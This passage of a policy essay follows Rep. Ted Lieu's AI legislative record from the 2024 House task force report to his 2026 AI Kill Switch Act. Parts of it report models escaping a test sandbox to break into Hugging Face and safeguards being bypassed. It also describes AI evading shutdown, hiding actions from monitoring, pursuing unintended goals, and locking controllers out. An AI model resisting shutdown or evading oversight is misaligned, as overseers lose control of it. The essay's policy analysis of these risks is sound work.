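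**Civil rights.** On discrimination, the members leaned towards the first of Lieu's two routes. They wanted humans involved in highly consequential decisions, agencies that understand how AI discriminates, regulators with enough expertise and money, openness with the people affected, and technical standards for reducing bias. In the hiring example, openness would help most, since a rejected woman would learn that software had screened her. Human involvement might help very little, because a recruiter who reads only the applications the software passes would see those of 60 men and 40 women, but not those of the other 60 women.

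**Open models.** In 2023 Lieu was still collecting opinions on whether companies should release models that anyone can download and alter. The task force recommended letting them continue for now. According to the text Axios quoted, the government should monitor the risks, but Congress should avoid "undue burdens on developers in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". Like Lieu's wait-and-see remarks in 2023, that standard is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, particularly because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

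### What happened to the bills?

The report did not include the list of bills that Lieu described in September. Axios reported after the press conference that disagreements over wording had made naming specific bills "counterproductive". Members broadly agreed that Congress should reduce harms such as bias, but disagreed on how. Obernolte said they had "some runway" to work through their differences. There was also little incentive to finish any AI legislation just before Republicans took control of the Senate and the White House.

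Nextgov later described the report as having "endorsed over a dozen AI-focused bills". The claim seems to come from Beyer, who said in May 2025 that all 24 members had endorsed 14 specific proposals. The report itself contains no such endorsement, though both accounts could be roughly true if the members agreed on a list among themselves and then left it out. The report does mention at least one bill, the CREATE AI Act, but there the members said only that the government should monitor the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) "in preparation for a possible full-scale NAIRR". That is much more cautious than Lieu's remarks about the physicist and the five companies.

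The report left out even its leaders' own work. Axios listed several bills that would have carried out the recommendations, including Clarke's bill on bias and the AI Grand Challenges Act, which Obernolte and Lieu sponsored together to reward researchers for solving problems in fields such as health. Another, by Deborah Ross and Obernolte, would have kept a federal agency's databases up to date as AI develops. Since Obernolte and Lieu led the report as chair and co-chair, the bills were probably left out because of the decision to avoid bills altogether rather than opposition to any one of them.

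The official wording also changed between February and December. In February, the Speaker's office had promised "bipartisan policy proposals". *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, the December announcement from Hakeem Jeffries' office, left out that phrase and described principles and recommendations "that may be appropriate".

A list of 14 bills would have been more useful than 89 recommendations, many of which ask Congress to explore, support or monitor something. It would have given the next Congress texts to amend and the public a way to check whether members followed through. The argument for leaving bills out is that the report could have lost its unanimity, and perhaps its influence with the incoming administration, over one disputed clause. But agreement on aims had not been enough to get bills passed. Foster said at the press conference that visas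 for international science students had "overwhelming bipartisan support" and that he still failed every year to get them into the large end-of-session packages.

A sectoral approach needs regulators who can test software, but Axios reported that the spending bill then before Congress would keep important technology agencies underfunded. Some Republicans wanted to give the agencies more money. Obernolte, who had sounded more concerned about this in March, said that resources included money, but that many departments "have the resources that they need already".

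### Praise, criticism and the "first step"

Business groups were pleased. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the recommendations "closely align" with its own call for sector-specific, risk-based rules. Perhaps the warmest of the fifteen responses in Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024) came from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who thought the report "precisely outlines what to regulate, who should regulate it, and how". He is right that the report identifies who should regulate, namely existing agencies, but his praise is generous on what to regulate and how, given that the members could not agree on how to deal with bias.

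Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made nearly the opposite assessment. She said the report touched on many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations" and leaned heavily towards adopting AI, even in sectors where the benefits were unproven. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights was friendlier and thanked Lieu by name, but still wanted regular testing, a ban on biased AI and specific measures against election disinformation.

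The preemption chapter drew the oddest responses. Castro read it as showing the benefits of a single national framework. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union concluded from it that Congress should avoid preempting state laws unnecessarily. Thierer, the R Street analyst, complained that the report "completely punts" on the question, which is the most accurate reading. His fear that a patchwork of state laws could make the rest of the recommendations irrelevant seems exaggerated, since funding research or training civil servants doesn't depend on state laws like Colorado's.

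The most serious objection, in Iyer and Hendrix, came from Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology. She argued that the task force had chosen to regulate after the fact, sector by sector, when it should have called for basic safeguards and transparency early in a product's development. She said Congress had also waited to regulate social media, and the harms were now visible. The hiring example supports her, because the law on unequal pass rates is clear and the company still rejects 60 women before anyone enforces it. The task force's best reply is that Congress doesn't yet know which checks to require for most uses of AI, and that bad ones would be hard to repeal. That is a reason to start with a few well-understood uses. Hiring is probably the best understood, and has had a numerical test since 1978.

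In a statement released by the Office of Hakeem Jeffries, Lieu called the initial report "only the first step" and said of the members that "we don't know what we don't know". Obernolte told the press conference that the report was "the beginning" and would be effective only if future Congresses acted on it.

This is a fair answer to people who wanted more detail or more subjects. Antitrust, for example, appears only in an appendix on areas for future exploration, which annoyed Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty. It does not answer Fazlullah, because acting late was the members' choice, not a gap they had yet to fill. The answer also assumed that somebody would take the second step. The task force's work ended with the report, and when the members presented it, Obernolte did not know whether Johnson would renew the group. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the task force,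 hoped the Speaker would either renew it or replace it with a more formal select subcommittee.

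## What Congress did next and how Lieu's position changed, 2025 to 2026

House leaders let the task force lapse when the new Congress began in January 2025. According to a September 2026 article excerpted on the *Artificial Intelligence* page of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Obernolte wanted something stronger than a renewal and asked Republican leaders for a special committee that would draft legislation. Lieu made much the same request in the Los Angeles Times, but the task force's two leaders apparently did not get the committee. Jeffries later convened a commission on AI for House Democrats, with Lieu as one of three co-chairs.

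### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed one law on deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Online platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

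Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Act in June 2024, six months before the task force's final report, so it did not come out of the task force's work. But it fits the report's approach, because it deals only with an old harm that AI has made much easier to commit. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and one of the two votes against came from Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who had served on the task force. The removal rule is the riskier half of the Act, because the 48-hour deadline gives platforms a strong incentive to delete first and the Act has few safeguards against false complaints. The Act also does nothing about fake election content, the one worry that all eight members in TIME's survey had shared.

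In July 2026 Lieu told The Hill that he could not name "a single law passed this term by House Republican leadership" with any guardrails on AI (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026). The Take It Down Act is such a law, but his complaint is fairer if he meant rules on how companies build and test their models, since Congress had passed none.

### Twenty bills in one

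The final report left out the list of bills that Lieu had promised in September 2024. Sixteen months after the report, on 27 April 2026, Lieu and Obernolte introduced something like that list, the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes voluntary standards and testing frameworks, shared research resources, prize competitions, new rules for how federal agencies buy and use AI, and money for training. The bill would also give victims of deepfakes stronger legal remedies, protect whistleblowers who report AI risks, and raise penalties for fraud and impersonation committed with AI. Lieu had been suggesting penalties of that kind since March 2024.

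Lieu told CNBC that the bill "is not designed to be controversial," in an article his office posted on his website as *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers* (2026). He said it drew on other members' bipartisan bills and the task force's recommendations, and that he was trying to get something done that term. He kept it uncontroversial by leaving open whether federal law should preempt state AI laws and whether companies should have to test AI used in places like schools and critical infrastructure. Apart from the criminal penalties and the protection for whistleblowers, the bill would require very little of AI companies.

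PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) called the bill an "omnibus", a word both sponsors had avoided in 2024. The label is only partly accurate, since the bill omits the hardest parts of the subject. But it does package small bills together, so a dispute over one can hold up the others. The sponsors presumably thought House leaders were more likely to find time for one vote on AI than for twenty.

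The package does not appear to have advanced since its introduction, so there is little sign that the bet has succeeded. The House Science Committee has gone back to single bills. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, the committee sent the full House a bill on making federal data usable for AI and another on AI security, the second with a rewritten text from Obernolte.

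### A ceiling or a floor?

The task force had declined to choose among the ways of preempting state laws, and in 2025 preemption became the main fight over AI in Congress. House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, as ITPro reported in *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a "terrible idea"*. The clause would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the clause on 1 July. Supporters then tried to attach a freeze on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, and by December Lieu was saying that it "was not going to get in".

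Lieu did not object to preemption itself. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), he called a patchwork of state laws inefficient and "not ideal" but said states were justified in acting until Congress set a "reasonable standard". He said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing". When Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws later that month, Lieu's office said only Congress could preempt them.

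Obernolte agreed that Congress should be the one to act. On 4 June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), the bill would create a federal framework for governing AI. It would override state laws on how companies develop models for three years, but leave alone state laws on how people use AI, laws that apply to everyone, and the right to sue under common law.

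That division between development and use is the best argument for a single national rule. A hospital in Texas can follow Texas rules on medical AI without affecting anyone in Ohio. But a company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so one large state's rule on training in practice governs the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. Fifty legislatures could each demand a different audit of the same model. They can also change their rules every year, and Obernolte had wanted durable rules since 2024. The draft differs from the ten-year freeze on the two points that had made the freeze so unpopular: it offers federal rules in exchange, and it expires.

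In his interview with The Hill, Lieu praised Obernolte and Trahan for trying. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, the Democratic commission he co-chairs, had been less warm the day the draft was released, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". But Lieu thought it "a little dangerous to have a ceiling rather than a floor", since states could not go beyond a ceiling. He said a ceiling would need a very strong federal standard, and that nobody knew what AI would look like in two or three years.

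Lieu has the stronger argument, mainly because of Congress's own record. A ceiling works only if Congress can raise it quickly, and Congress took more than three years after ChatGPT's release to produce a draft. Limiting the ceiling to three years reduces the damage, but that is about the length of time that worried Lieu. The cost of a floor also depends on the rule. Sending incident reports to several states on different deadlines is a nuisance, but a company with billions in revenue can afford it. Obernolte's argument would be much stronger if two states required incompatible changes to the model itself.

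The two sides have since moved closer. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that a summary Trahan published on 19 November would instead keep state laws with stronger protections, though no revised bill had followed. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which would also set a federal minimum that states could exceed. To win over industry, he has borrowed Obernolte's argument, asking companies on 9 November whether they would rather have rules from the federal government or from 50 states. In early December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that a Utah legislator,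 an industry representative and a privacy advocate still disagreed about preemption.

### "I am still freaked out by AI"

In 2023 Lieu had said that a law on AI could come too early, and in the spring of 2024 he was "still gathering data". He sounds similarly patient in Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *California lawmaker Ted Lieu discusses AI regulation and legislative efforts* (2025), an April article about a podcast. He called AI "simultaneously amazing and alarming", supported open models for academic and government research, and compared its effect on jobs to that of the word processor, which eliminated some secretarial jobs but created other work. The American Bazaar quoted him, apparently from the same interview, as saying "we have to wait and see". The April article treats the 2024 election as still to come, so these may be his views from 2024.

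By November 2025 Lieu no longer wanted to wait, and in a TEDx talk in Los Angeles he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible, according to his office. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which gained its modern powers in the 1930s after a medicine containing a form of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. He used this example to urge Congress to be "proactive", although Congress had acted after the deaths in that case.

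Lieu also became more pessimistic about jobs. In December 2025 he cited a payroll survey showing that private employers had shed 32,000 jobs in November, and said companies were finding that they "can do tasks with nine people instead of ten". One month of payroll data is weak evidence for this, since employers cut jobs for many reasons. But at least in Broadband Breakfast's account, he no longer said that technology creates more jobs than it destroys.

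Lieu told The Hill on 15 July 2026, "I am still freaked out by AI, and it's actually accelerated much more quickly ..." His opening words echoed the headline of his 2023 article.

Lieu's level of concern had changed, and so had the dangers he described. In 2023 he gave nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as examples. In his Fox News opinion piece *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), the danger is an ordinary commercial model that pursues its task too hard. He wrote that if he sends his son out with $4 for milk and the price is $5, his son comes home without milk and does not rob a bank. He thought AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, lacked that common sense. In 2025 he had an agent pitch one of his articles to the Los Angeles Times, but he gave it a new email account because he could not predict what it would do with his real one.

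### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 led to a bill addressing this worry. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

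Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after that disclosure, on 23 July, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company if the company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update both definitions every year.

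A covered company would need to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. The department would also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The government's power to give orders depends on a "covered incident" outside testing. The bill lists four kinds:

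- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Suppose a bank's AI agent starts moving money for a purpose nobody gave it. The company behind the model must report this within 15 days of finding out. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, may then order a proportionate response, such as suspending that kind of use. The company must comply, preserve the model and its records, and warn users where it can. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking the secretary to reconsider does not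 pause the order, and the request counts as refused if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day.

Fifteen days is a long time in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which by Lieu's account involved tens of thousands of actions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that emergency shutdown systems are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when a hazard appears. A cabinet secretary who must consult two other officials would act much more slowly. In a fast incident, the company's ability to stop the model would matter far more than the government's power to order a shutdown.

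### Would it have covered the incidents behind it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". Based on the text as introduced, it is doubtful that the bill addresses the problems caused by either incident.

The break-in at Hugging Face began inside a test, and the bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing". One of the models involved was unreleased, so it had no revenue or outside customers. Lieu could reply that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in such an environment, but it does not define "other structured testing". The exemption is useful because companies that had to report every alarming test result might run fewer tests. Congress could keep that benefit by exempting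 only behaviour that stays inside the test.

The Anthropic case doesn't match the bill's terms any better, because researchers had found a weakness and the bill allows an order only once an incident "has occurred". Lieu's opinion piece describes a power over any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", which is broader than the power in the bill he introduced.

The revenue test may leave another gap. If CISA applied it to each model separately, a model released in March would have no revenue from the year before, so the law would not cover it during its first months, when people know least about the model. CISA could fix this by rule, and probably would.

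### The critics

The most detailed criticism of the bill is a CyberScoop opinion piece, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*. It compares the switch to a 1993 government encryption chip with built-in access for law enforcement, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. It argues that a required off switch is a weakness attackers will look for, and that it becomes more dangerous as banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents.

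The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Clipper Chip gave the government a way into other people's devices, while Lieu's bill leaves the shutdown switch with the company, on servers it already controls. Anthropic took two models offline for every user in June without any such law. The argument about dependence is better, since a mistaken shutdown of a model that runs part of a power grid could do real damage. The bill directs the department to consider that risk and the use of backup systems, but it does not require a backup.

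CyberScoop's piece also objects that computing cost and revenue are poor measures of danger, that CISA would have too much discretion, and that foreign governments will not want AI that Washington can turn off. That last concern predated the bill. The day before the bill appeared, Reuters had reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a Politico story on the site of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu used the same phrase in the bill's title, which is unlikely to have eased the concern.

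Others doubt that the switch would work. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the same possibility and adds that the scheme relies on private companies to cooperate. Legally requiring a switch doesn't guarantee that it will work against a model that resists. For that, engineers would have to keep the switch out of the model's reach and test it against models that try to disable it, and the bill requires neither. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after enactment, while the voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are due only after 180.

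Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that kill switch proposals leave it unclear who activates the switch, what gets shut off and when that is justified. Lieu's bill is clear enough about who activates it but vaguer about when, because pursuing an unintended goal could describe anything from an attack on a power grid to an AI customer service agent issuing too many refunds.

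Lieu has replied to two of the main objections to the bill. When people say the government already has the tools, he points to the Anthropic episode, in which officials used "a blunt trade instrument" and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. This is his strongest argument, though it supports the graduated orders more than the switch itself. When asked whether the bill would slow innovation, he told CNBC that "we don't slow down how they build their models" and compared it to crash testing for cars, in Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Product recalls, which he used as a comparison in the Fox News piece, are a closer match, because carmakers crash-test cars before selling them and the bill requires no test before release.

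He conceded in the same interview that the bill does not cover open-weight models, which no company can switch off once people have downloaded them, and called this "a difficult problem."

### Small bill, large risk

The bill takes the form Lieu and Obernolte recommended in 2024. It covers one problem and a handful of companies, and it leaves the details to an agency that can revise them each year, as Lieu had wanted regulators to do since 2023. It most closely resembles his nuclear launch bill, which also set a narrow rule for a catastrophic risk before any disaster had occurred.

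Lieu now departs from Obernolte's version of the incremental approach, which started with near, well-understood harms. He wants Congress to deal with loss of control before it has passed a law on hiring software. The bill also fits poorly with sectoral regulation, since it would give one department power over general-purpose models in every field. The final report had warned against burdening developers without "clear, demonstrable risk", though Lieu would say that the events of summer 2026 demonstrated that risk.

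Lieu has not moved as far as some. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and renewed a call to pause advanced AI development, Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Lieu's bill does not limit what companies may train. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who supports the bill, called it "a great step" but said the risk of extinction from superintelligence needed more work.

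By late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January, and calls it "a common sense idea". He cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement. The Senate may be harder to persuade. In September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a separate kill switch bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, saying Congress needed to understand the subject better (Bolt, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*).

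If Lieu's bill does not pass by early January, it expires and he will have to introduce it again. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and will control the chamber. The explanation he gave in 2024 for why the House passed so little would also no longer apply.
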